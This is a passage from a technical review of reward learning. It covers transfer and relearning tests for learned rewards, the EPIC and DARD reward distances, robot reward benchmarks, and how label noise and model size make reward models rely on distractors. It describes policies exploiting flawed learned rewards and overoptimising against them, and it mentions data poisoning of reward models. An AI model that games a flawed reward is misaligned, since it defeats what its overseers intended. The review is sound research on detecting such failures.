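| Seaquest | No | 934.0 | 540.0 |

In Seaquest, removing the score lowered the return of the policy trained on the learned reward by 24%, from 712 to 540. The return of the policy trained on the true reward fell by 47%, so the first policy's return rose from 41% to 58% of the second's, even though the learned reward had lost the feature it relied on most. Without this comparison, the Seaquest result would have looked like a clear transfer failure. In Breakout, where the learned reward's output did not change, the share fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. Each figure appears to come from a single trained policy, so chance may account for some of these changes.

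Changing a distractor and checking whether the reward model's output changes shows whether the model depends on that distractor under the tested conditions. Even if the output changes, a policy trained on the model may still be good. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes every output but leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the values of the two best states changes only two outputs but can ruin the policy. The same kind of test applies to other reward models, such as by swapping the colours of the boxes a robot chooses between or rewriting an answer so that only its length or style changes.

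### Changing the starting state or the dynamics

DERAIL also includes InitShift, a minimal test of a changed starting point. The environment is a tree with two levels of choices and four final states. An expert starts at the root and always goes to the best final state, which has a reward of 2. The learner starts one step down the other branch, where it can reach only the final states with rewards of 1 and −1.

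The demonstrations contain no information about that choice. Methods that learn from them performed about as well as random choice when they based the reward on the state alone, and worse than random when they based it on both the state and the action. The expert had only taken the second of the two available actions, so the methods using state and action learned to reward that action, which leads to −1 from the learner's starting point. The preference-based method succeeded because its comparisons came from trajectories that began at the new starting point.

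A failure on InitShift therefore reflects what the training data leave out, and a better algorithm could not correct it. The preference method trained under the test conditions, so its success shows the advantage of collecting feedback where the learner will operate, but does not show that its reward transfers.

A change in dynamics, meaning what happens after each action, can expose a subtler fault. To build another reward function that fits the same demonstrations, one can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

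$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This is called potential shaping. It does not change the best policy, because the additions cancel along any trajectory except for a term at each end. An algorithm that learns from demonstrations in one environment therefore cannot tell a shaped reward from the true one.

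A learned reward can fail to transfer when the reward model takes the state and action as input but not the next state. Suppose that turning left at a fork leads to a cell near the goal with a potential of 5, that every other cell has a potential of 0, and that there is no discounting. The learned reward includes a bonus of 5 for turning left at the fork and a penalty of 5 for returning from that cell, so the two cancel over a round trip. If the exits are then swapped so that left leads to a dead end, the bonus for turning left remains, but returning from the dead end carries no penalty. The agent can collect 5 on every round trip without approaching the goal.

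Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward based on the state alone avoids this problem if the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics meet a condition on how states connect. A state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour then equals the true reward up to a constant. In their method, a discriminator network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from that of the current policy, while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. The discriminator contains the expression $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. The $h$ terms account for the shaping, and $g$ is used as the reward after training.

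They tested whether such rewards transfer by training new policies on them in two changed environments. In one, a point must reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall during training and the right side in the test. In the other, a four-legged robot called Ant learns to run, and in the test its two front legs are shortened and disabled. The table gives average true scores over five runs. Guided cost learning is another method that learns rewards from demonstrations with a discriminator. The copied policy comes from an imitation method that learns no reusable reward.

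| What the new environment received | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Guided cost learning, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Guided cost learning, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only adversarial reward did almost as well as the true reward, while the version that also used actions encouraged the agent to follow the old route into the wall. With the damaged robot, the state-only reward produced 41% of the true reward's score. This was enough for the robot to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, which the expert had never done.

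Guided cost learning scored poorly for a different reason. On the undamaged Ant, it scored 460.6 against the expert's 1,537.9, so it had not learned the original task well, and a transfer test is informative only if the reward works before the change.

The damaged-robot result may be hard to reproduce. *f-IRL* (2020) used code from the original study but could not match its results for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, so it reported the original scores instead. The state-only restriction also limits what the reward can express. It rules out Reacher's penalty on torque, for example. In a Half Cheetah test with no change in dynamics, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8.

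Later work doesn't rely on this restriction alone to learn transferable rewards. Villin and colleagues collect demonstrations under several sets of dynamics. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a driver who demonstrates on a closed test track for a car that will drive on city streets. It argues for taking the streets into account while learning the reward, instead of learning it from the track alone and transferring it afterwards.

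### Changing the learner

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. Gleave and colleagues applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to the maze task. The policies trained alongside the rewards did well, with average returns of −5.43 for the state-only version and −5.05 for the version with actions. They then trained new agents from scratch on the learned rewards, with the maze wall in its original place. These agents scored −27.3 and −30.7, while agents trained on the true reward scored −5.19.

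Relearning tests a learned reward by freezing it and training a new agent on it from scratch. The test is demanding because a reward model trained alongside a policy only has to be accurate about that policy's current behaviour. The new agent starts with random behaviour, passes through different states, and may never reach the states where the reward is accurate.

The state-only result conflicts with that of Fu and colleagues, who reported success when they also trained new policies on a frozen reward, in a harder version of the maze. The two studies used different code, which may matter a great deal. On another DERAIL task, Freire and colleagues found that one implementation of this algorithm came close to the expert's performance while another did worse than random.

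McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied relearning for rewards learned from preference comparisons. They used Half Cheetah and generated the preference labels from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry model. Every run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, and only the original agent's training time varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total (20,000 to 160,000 per round). For each training budget they learned ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each.

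A larger budget improved the performance of the agent trained alongside the reward but worsened that of new agents. Choosing the budget by the original agent's performance would therefore have given the worst reward for new agents.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the mix of comparisons. With 8 million steps, the original agent quickly becomes good, so most of the clips sent for comparison show fast running, whereas with 1 million steps the clips range from poor to good behaviour. A model trained mostly on good behaviour may overfit to it and give poor guidance to a new agent that cannot yet run. The contents of the two datasets fit this account, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by adding comparisons of poor behaviour to the high-budget data.

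The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid world, where the new agents performed about as well when the original agent had trained for longer. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment the original agent either finds the best policy or fails completely, so there is little room for a gradual decline. In a different grid world, averaging five reward models prevented relearning failures.

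The length of the new agent's training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from an imperfect reward function and learns a correction from preferences. New agents with different random seeds generally did well on the repaired rewards, even with longer training. In a blood-glucose simulator, however, performance declined when the agent trained for substantially more steps than the repair had used. The paper advises training new agents for the same number of steps as the repair. The repaired reward is therefore only known to be safe up to a certain amount of optimisation.

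The choice of success measure can make a relearning test too easy. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learned rewards for ship navigation in the Arctic and trained new agents on them. With two types of nonlinear reward, the agents reached goals withheld from training in 59% of attempts, against 8.9% for random actions. But complete routes generated from the same rewards were 12 to 14 times the correct length. A frozen discriminator from an imitation method, which is not meant to serve as a reward, did about as well at reaching goals (62%). The best result was 81%, from a state-only reward with the shaping terms separated out, as Fu and colleagues recommend.

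A failed relearning run does not always mean the reward is wrong. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) shows that even hand-written rewards can suit one learner and not another. In the paper's task, an agent in a grid has to drink before it can eat, and its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers tested 5,196 such functions with a standard learning algorithm under different settings and ranked them by the true score they produced.

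The rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for two learning rates. One reward function's estimated total score was between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 with 0.99. For six pairs of learning algorithms, tested on a smaller set of 107 reward functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

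Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this task. In 53% of cases, the reward favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-two people tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a function that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted.

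A relearning test therefore needs two controls. Training the same new learner on the true reward shows whether it can solve the task. Comparing policies' scores under the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did on Reacher, shows whether the optimiser failed or the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. Both controls are easy to run in simulation, but the first is impossible when nobody can write down the true reward.

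### Inspecting the reward function directly

Testing a learned reward by training policies on it is slow, and a poor result can come from errors in the reward or in the training. Michaud and colleagues instead used saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's output responds to each part of its input. One version computes the gradient, which measures how much the predicted reward changes when each pixel changes slightly. Another blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the prediction changes. The gradient suits small grids, where each pixel matters separately, and blurring suits video games, where the important objects cover many pixels.

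The gradient map gave the first clue about the goal-block rule. It showed that the learned reward responded almost entirely to the image after the agent's move, whereas the true reward depends on where the goal was before the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed the rule from the map and then checked it with the handmade images.

Gradients describe only small changes around a given input. In the spin example from the previous section, the gradient is 1.0 for closeness and 0.05 for spin at every point, so a saliency map would make spin look unimportant even though a policy can exploit it.

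Gleave and colleagues propose a direct numerical comparison between two reward functions, called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has three steps.

1. Remove any potential shaping. EPIC replaces each reward function $R$ with
$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$
where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping has raised the reward for leaving state $s$, it has also raised the average reward for leaving $s$ towards a random state, and the subtraction cancels it. The same happens for $s'$, and the last term removes a constant.
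2. Choose a coverage distribution, which is a collection of transitions on which to compare the functions, and calculate both adjusted rewards for each transition.
3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of values and convert it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference.

The distance is 0 for functions that are equivalent on the chosen transitions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

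The coverage distribution chosen in the second step can determine whether two reward functions appear similar. When rewards depend only on the state, as in the spin example, the first step has no effect on the correlation between the functions. Over the training ranges, the correlation of 0.995 gives an EPIC distance of 0.05. If the coverage distribution includes spin speeds spread evenly from 0 to 100, the correlation between the same two functions falls to 0.20 and the distance rises to 0.63.

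Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in the maze with a reward function they called *Mirage*. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. They compared it with four learned rewards, using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The last two columns give the average true return of new agents in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.19 and −6.59.

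| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
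| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The four learned rewards rank the same in all three distance columns, and a small distance goes with a good return in both mazes. This is a considerable advantage over training policies, which tests a reward in only one environment at a time. But Mirage looks like the best reward in the table under the random or the expert coverage, even though new agents trained on it do about as badly as those trained on the worst reward. The expert never goes near the remote spot, and the random policy rarely reaches it. The mixture does reach it, because it often gets round the wall and then wanders off.

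Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make such comparisons fail, so it does not show how often they fail. But the learned reward that produced Tien and colleagues' spinning arm failed in a similar way.

The theory behind EPIC requires suitable coverage as well. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using reward $R_B$ in place of $R_A$ is at most

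$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B).$$

Here $K$ is large enough that neither reward's best policy visits any transition more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If either policy visits a transition that the distribution leaves out, no such $K$ exists and the guarantee does not hold. The bound is also loose. It is 1,600 times the distance when $\gamma = 0.99$ and both $K$ and the size of the reward equal 1.

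*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC can guarantee low regret relative to the gap between the best and the worst policy. Part of a reward function's size may have no effect on which policy is better in a given environment, so a regret bound that scales with the whole function can exceed that entire gap.

A large distance does not prove that a reward will fail, either. In McKinney and colleagues' 10 × 10 grid world, the EPIC distance began to grow after 400,000 training steps, but the new agents did not get noticeably worse.

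### Impossible transitions

EPIC is particularly problematic for learned rewards because, to remove shaping, it pairs each state with other states drawn at random, and many of these pairs are physically impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains no such transitions, so the reward model's output on them is arbitrary, and EPIC penalises the model for the error.

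Their alternative is called the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It keeps the correlation step but uses a model of the dynamics to draw the states for the first step:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Now $S'$ is a state that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it can reach from $s'$ in one step, so the first two terms inside the brackets involve only possible transitions. The third term pairs $S'$ with $S''$, which may not be directly connected but are usually close together. The effect of shaping still cancels out.

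Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on a version of Reacher. They computed the distances in the table using transitions from a policy that acts at random. The return is the true return of a policy trained on each reward, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible transitions, random on others | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
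| Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The reward in the second row is wrong only about events that cannot occur, and it trains a good policy, but EPIC places it furthest from the true reward. EPIC also places the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression-based one, although the preference-based reward trains a far worse policy. DARD orders these two correctly, including with transitions from an expert policy, where the distances are 0.184 and 0.251. However, the DARD distances of 0.050 and 0.064 are close together for policies with returns of 82.3 and 32.8, so the size of a DARD distance is a poor guide here to how much performance one would lose.

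DARD's better ranking depends on the assumption that the dynamics will stay about the same. EPIC deliberately evaluates impossible transitions because they could become possible in another environment, and DARD lacks that protection. The assumption is reasonable for a robot arm that will keep its joints and motors, but a poor one for a reward that must still work after the damage in the Ant test. DARD also becomes sensitive to small errors when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, which happens with short time steps and smooth rewards such as the distance to a goal. Wulfe and colleagues found DARD poorly suited to the maze task for this reason.

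Both distances measure how far a learned reward is from the true one, so using them outside simulations requires a substitute for the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest training reward models by several methods and trusting the largest group of models that agree. This could catch errors peculiar to one method, but models trained on the same comparisons may all learn to rely on the same distractor.

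### Robot benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks change one condition at a time to test large models that estimate a robot's progress from video. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) groups these tests by what changes: the task, the camera view, the scene, or the robot's body. Scene changes include added distractor objects and new backgrounds.

*RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings from many robots and settings. Its own model had the lowest average error, 0.665, while the August 2025 version of GPT-5 had 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 ranked eleventh, with 0.906, even though Google trained it for judgements of this kind. GPT-5's error on one dataset was only 0.310. Accuracy varied so widely with the robot, the scene and the viewpoint that a model's average error is a poor guide to how it will do on a new robot.

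*RoboValue* (2026) isolates the effect of the robot's body by replacing one two-armed robot with another while keeping the goals and surroundings the same. On the new robot, the larger RoboReward model scored 100 on one of thirteen tasks and 0 on five others, while another model, RoboMeter, scored between 38 and 100. The benchmark compares each result with the same model's score on the original robot, because a model that failed there would fail again for reasons unrelated to the new body.

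These benchmarks measure how well a reward model agrees with reference judgements on recorded behaviour, so they are closer to tests of held-out accuracy under new conditions than to relearning tests. A model that passes has handled a new camera or a new robot arm. The recordings do not show what a policy would do after a million steps of training on the model's output, which is where the rewards for Reacher and Half Cheetah failed.

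## How model size and label noise interact with distractors

In any finite set of comparisons, some distractors correlate with the labels by chance. A larger network can use these correlations in more ways, and training on wrong labels encourages this because the causal features cannot explain those labels. Experiments in simulated robotics partly support the resulting prediction that large reward models trained on noisy labels depend most on distractors, but most experiments with language models find that larger reward models are more robust to optimisation.

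### Chance correlation

Write each label as +1 or −1, and scale each distractor's difference between the two options to have mean 0 and variance 1. If a distractor is pure noise, its correlation with the labels over $n$ independent comparisons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $d$ such distractors, the expected size of the largest correlation, positive or negative, is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}} .$$

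For $d = 500$, the largest number of random inputs in the NoisyObs task, this is 0.37 with 100 comparisons and 0.04 with 10,000.

More data does not remove a real correlation between a distractor and the labels. Suppose a labeller picks the option with more of some distractor in 10% of comparisons and judges the rest correctly. If the distractor is unrelated to the true reward and its differences follow a normal distribution, its correlation with the labels is about 0.08. With 100 comparisons, chance correlations of up to 0.37 hide it. With 10,000, it is twice as large as the largest chance correlation, and it stays at about 0.08 even with a million.

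The number of comparisons in the formula should include only independent ones, and many datasets have fewer of these than their total suggests. Tien and colleagues formed their 780 comparisons from all pairs of 40 trajectories, and their 52,326 from all pairs of 324. Chance correlations in such data depend mainly on the number of trajectories. If Reacher's eight distractors were pure noise, the formula would allow a chance correlation of 0.37 with 40 trajectories and 0.13 with 324.

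### How a network fits wrong labels

Suppose trajectory $A$ is better than $B$ but is labelled as worse. A reward model that correctly uses only the causal features cannot fit this label. A network can still lower its loss by rewarding distractor values that set this pair apart. This changes the predictions for many other pairs when there are few distractors, but when there are many, each pair has a nearly unique combination of values, so the network can change one prediction and leave the rest almost untouched. A hidden unit that computes a new combination of distractors acts as an additional distractor, so a wider network has more of them even with the same inputs.

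Comparing the same trajectories repeatedly limits this kind of memorisation. A reward model gives each trajectory one total reward, so even a very large model can't fit three labels that prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. In Tien and colleagues' largest dataset, each trajectory appears in 323 comparisons, so an isolated wrong label usually conflicts with many correct ones. When each trajectory appears in only one comparison, the labels can't conflict, and a large enough model can fit every label, including the wrong ones.

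Completely random label errors act much like a loss of data. In the linear model that Moya and colleagues analyse, flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of labels at random multiplies the average difference between winners and losers by $1-2\varepsilon$ for every feature. With unlimited data, the distractors keep the same weight relative to the causal features. But chance correlations do not shrink, so $n$ noisy comparisons are worth only about $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones, which is 64% as many at a 10% error rate and 4% at 40%. Errors that favour a particular feature are worse, because they create a real correlation, like that of the careless labeller above.

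### Larger networks in simulated robotics

Tien and colleagues compared their usual reward network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, to one with three hidden layers of 256 units and more than ten times as many weights. They measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on states visited during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

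The policies' performance gives a less uniform picture:

- On Feeding with 52,326 comparisons, performance rose steadily with the size of the reward model.
- On Reacher with 52,326 comparisons, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network.
- With 780 comparisons, larger networks generally did worse.

In these experiments, unlike most others in the paper, validation accuracy tended to agree with the policy's performance. The decline with 780 comparisons is therefore probably narrow overfitting, which more data would reduce.

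Tien and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence between the states in the training data and those the policy visited. On Feeding, a larger network raised the divergence in both comparisons, from 25.4 to 32.8 and from 4.7 to 9.9. On Reacher, it lowered the divergence from 64.2 to 57.7 in one comparison and raised it from 22.2 to 88.9 in another. More capacity can increase the shift away from the training data, though not reliably, and the Feeding result shows that a larger network can help when there is enough data.

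### Four kinds of imperfect labels

To study label noise, Tien and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model with two parameters taken from B-Pref:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,\big(r_t^A - r_t^B\big)\Big)} .$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a trajectory with $H$ steps, $\beta$ sets how consistently the labeller picks the better trajectory, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of earlier steps. Error-free labels correspond to an infinite $\beta$ and $\gamma = 1$. They tested four departures from error-free labelling, one at a time.

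| Labeller | What changes |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$, so errors are common only when two trajectories have similar rewards |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.99$, so the first of 50 steps counts 61% as much as the last |
| Skip | The labeller skips pairs in which both trajectories score below a threshold |
| Mistakes | Each label has a 10% chance of being flipped |

Only the first and last of these labellers make random errors. The myopic one judges consistently by a slightly different reward, and the skipping one leaves gaps in what the model learns about bad behaviour.

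When the labels were imperfect, the reward models' test accuracy stayed high but the policies became much worse. Reward models trained on labels from the stochastic and skipping labellers had test accuracy at least as high as those trained on error-free labels. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had an accuracy of 0.985.

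The stochastic labeller did surprising damage given that it mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. By the calculation above, random errors at that rate would be equivalent to losing about 11% of the data. Yet more data made the policy worse when the labels were noisy, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed (2.7% with 7,140 comparisons and 2.9% with 52,326). This may be because the errors fall on trajectories with nearly equal rewards. Such trajectories may differ mostly in their distractors, so a network has little else to use when fitting a wrong label.

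The interaction with distractors is clearest on Feeding, where 21 of the 40 inputs are distractors. The table shows the estimated divergence between the reward model's training data and the policy's behaviour.

| Setting | Error-free labels | Stochastic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, with distractors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without distractors | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | 6.8 | 8.9 |
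| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Label noise raised the divergence on Feeding by 8.5 with distractors and by 1.1 without them. With error-free labels, the divergence was lower when distractors were present. Policy performance showed the same joint effect, falling sharply when noise and distractors occurred together. On Reacher with the larger dataset, however, noise slightly reduced the divergence, so this interaction may not hold on other tasks.

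The EPIC distances for Feeding with distractors follow the same pattern as those for network size. On the training states, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one learned from error-free labels (0.165), so a designer who checked only those states would have preferred the noisy labels. On the states the policy reached, however, the noisy-label reward was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

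### Errors that depend on what the labeller sees

Human errors are rarely spread evenly over all comparisons. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated labellers whose chance of error depends on the trajectories. They concentrated the wrong labels in several ways:

- **Similarity:** pairs that are close together, either in their raw values or in a compressed representation learned by another network.
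- **Magnitude:** pairs that differ greatly in the torques applied to the joints, which can make movement look unstable.
- **Margin:** pairs to which the current reward model gives almost equal scores.
- **Hybrid:** pairs chosen by a mixture of the margin rule and one of the others.

Researchers used RIME to train simulated walking and running robots with 10% to 40% of labels wrong, and compared the results with those from random errors at the same rate. RIME treats a label as suspect when it disagrees strongly with the reward model's prediction. It has difficulty with wrong labels on pairs the model scores as nearly equal, because neither label would disagree strongly with the prediction.

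At a 10% error rate, feature-dependent errors gave a lower average return than random ones in 83% of the combinations of task and error type. This was the highest share among the four error rates, compared with 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Each average comes from only five runs, and the returns vary widely. For the four-legged robot with 10% random errors, the mean return was 575 and the standard deviation was 270.

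The harm from label errors depends heavily on which labels are wrong. On Half Cheetah with 40% of labels wrong, the return was 309 when the errors were random, 270 when they were on trajectories with similar raw values, and 2 when they were on pairs the reward model scored almost equally. Li and colleagues suggest that errors on similar trajectories do less harm because those trajectories also have similar true rewards.

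Errors by vision-language models, which judge images, followed the same pattern. On a pole-balancing task, a small model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly pairs of similar images. The resulting policy scored −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate (scores closer to zero are better). This advantage disappeared at low error rates. A larger model with 7% errors led to a score of −158, compared with −22 for random errors, though Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

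These experiments measured policies' returns, not whether the reward models relied on particular features. They show that an error rate alone is a poor guide to how harmful the errors are. For distractors, the most harmful error is probably a consistent preference for one side, because any comparison where the true rewards are close then teaches the model to value the distractor.

### Theory on model size and spurious cues

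*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known argument that larger models depend more on spurious correlations. The paper studied image classifiers, including overparameterised ones, which had more than enough weights to fit every training label. One task was to identify blond hair in photographs of faces, where hair colour correlated with gender. Another was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, where waterbirds usually appeared against water. Sagawa and colleagues measured error on whichever combination of label and cue the model handled worst, such as blond men.

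| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, overparameterised models |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error improved with size in all three cases, so the usual accuracy measure would have favoured the large models.

They argue that this happens because training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 980 of 1,000 examples, while the causal feature is noisy and gives the right answer in only 900. A model that uses the cue has to memorise 20 exceptions, and one that uses the causal feature has to memorise 100. Each memorised example requires additional weight on noise features, and training without a penalty tends towards the solution with the smallest total squared weight, so the model uses the cue. A small model cannot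 memorise the exceptions, so it has to find a pattern that covers them.

This result has three conditions:

- The cue must agree with the label in most examples. When agreement and disagreement were equally common in the synthetic data, larger models did better on the worst group.
- The cue must be easier to read than the causal feature. When Sagawa and colleagues made the cue noisy enough, larger models again did better.
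- Training must give extra weight to the rare groups. Without this reweighting, worst-group error was poor at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of the result for linear classifiers with added noise features. If the cue is almost noiseless and agrees with the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a sufficiently overparameterised classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. At the boundary of these conditions, a classifier with no noise features has a worst-group error below one quarter. These conditions are extreme, but the experiments show the same effect under milder ones.

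Reward learning meets these conditions only in part. A standard preference loss does not give extra weight to rare groups, so the argument predicts that models of every size will rely on distractors, not that larger models will rely on them more. On Reacher, the reward model receives the exact offset from the target, so the causal feature is not noisy. Itch scratching fits the second condition better because the network has to infer from several inputs whether a scratch occurred. A labeller who responds directly to a distractor can also create this condition, but random label errors do not, because they obscure the distractor's association with the true preference as well as the causal feature's.

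Removing examples from the larger groups until all groups were equal in size reversed the effect of model size. For hair colour this left only 3.4% of the data, but an overparameterised model trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Balancing groups requires already knowing the distractor. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) proves that changing the loss can also work. With a suitable loss, a linear model can fit all its training data, including a small share of flipped labels, while its worst-group error approaches that share.

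*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* reaches a related result without reweighting. In ordinary linear regression with more samples than inputs, a distractor that correlates with a causal feature gets zero weight on average, even when the labels are noisy. A ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, can give the distractor a nonzero average weight. Suppose a causal feature has a true weight of 1 and a distractor has a true weight of 0, both with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 0.5$, the fitted weights are 0.625 and 0.125. Splitting the weight between two correlated inputs reduces the sum of squared weights, so the penalty moves some of the weight to the distractor.

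The paper then proves that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{p}\,\frac{\lambda}{\mu_1^2} ,$$

where $2d$ is the number of inputs, $n$ the number of samples and $p$ the number of trainable weights. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ describe the linear and nonlinear parts of the hidden units' response. The first term remains even when $\lambda = 0$, so a wide network can rely on a correlated distractor without any explicit penalty.

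The first term does not contain $p$, so once the network is very wide, adding units does not increase this reliance, while adding data reduces it. The theorem assumes that $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, that $p$ grows faster than $n$, and that the loss is the squared error. It therefore explains why a wide network may behave worse than a small linear model, but it does not predict that reward models get steadily worse as they grow.

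### Larger language reward models

The main evidence on the other side comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used it to label pairs of answers without noise. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised answers against each small model by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

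Let $d$ now stand for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) ,$$

where $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the rate at which over-optimisation erodes it. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a value of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak and the distance a policy can move before the reward falls. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. In both cases, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Larger reward models were therefore harder to over-optimise.

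Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to answers outside the training distribution. Under their assumptions, independent noise in the learned reward would not cause it. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, selecting for a higher learned reward still raises the true reward, by half as much as the learned reward rises.

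Reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, larger models generally improved faster. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same validation loss were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or the amount of training data. This differs from the robotics results, where validation accuracy was a poor guide.

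The experiment is a limited test of distractors because the reward it treats as true is itself a model trained on human labels. If that model has learned to value length, a smaller model that copies this preference counts as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out mismatches between the labels and what people want. The result shows that larger models copy a fixed reward more faithfully, including any distractors it contains.

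Newer studies mostly agree that larger models do better, with some exceptions at the largest sizes or with bad data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length when trained with direct preference optimisation and similar methods. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), in its overview of earlier work, reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimises less than one with 1 billion under these methods. But the overview also lists evidence that larger models are more susceptible to data poisoning, in which someone plants false examples in the training data.

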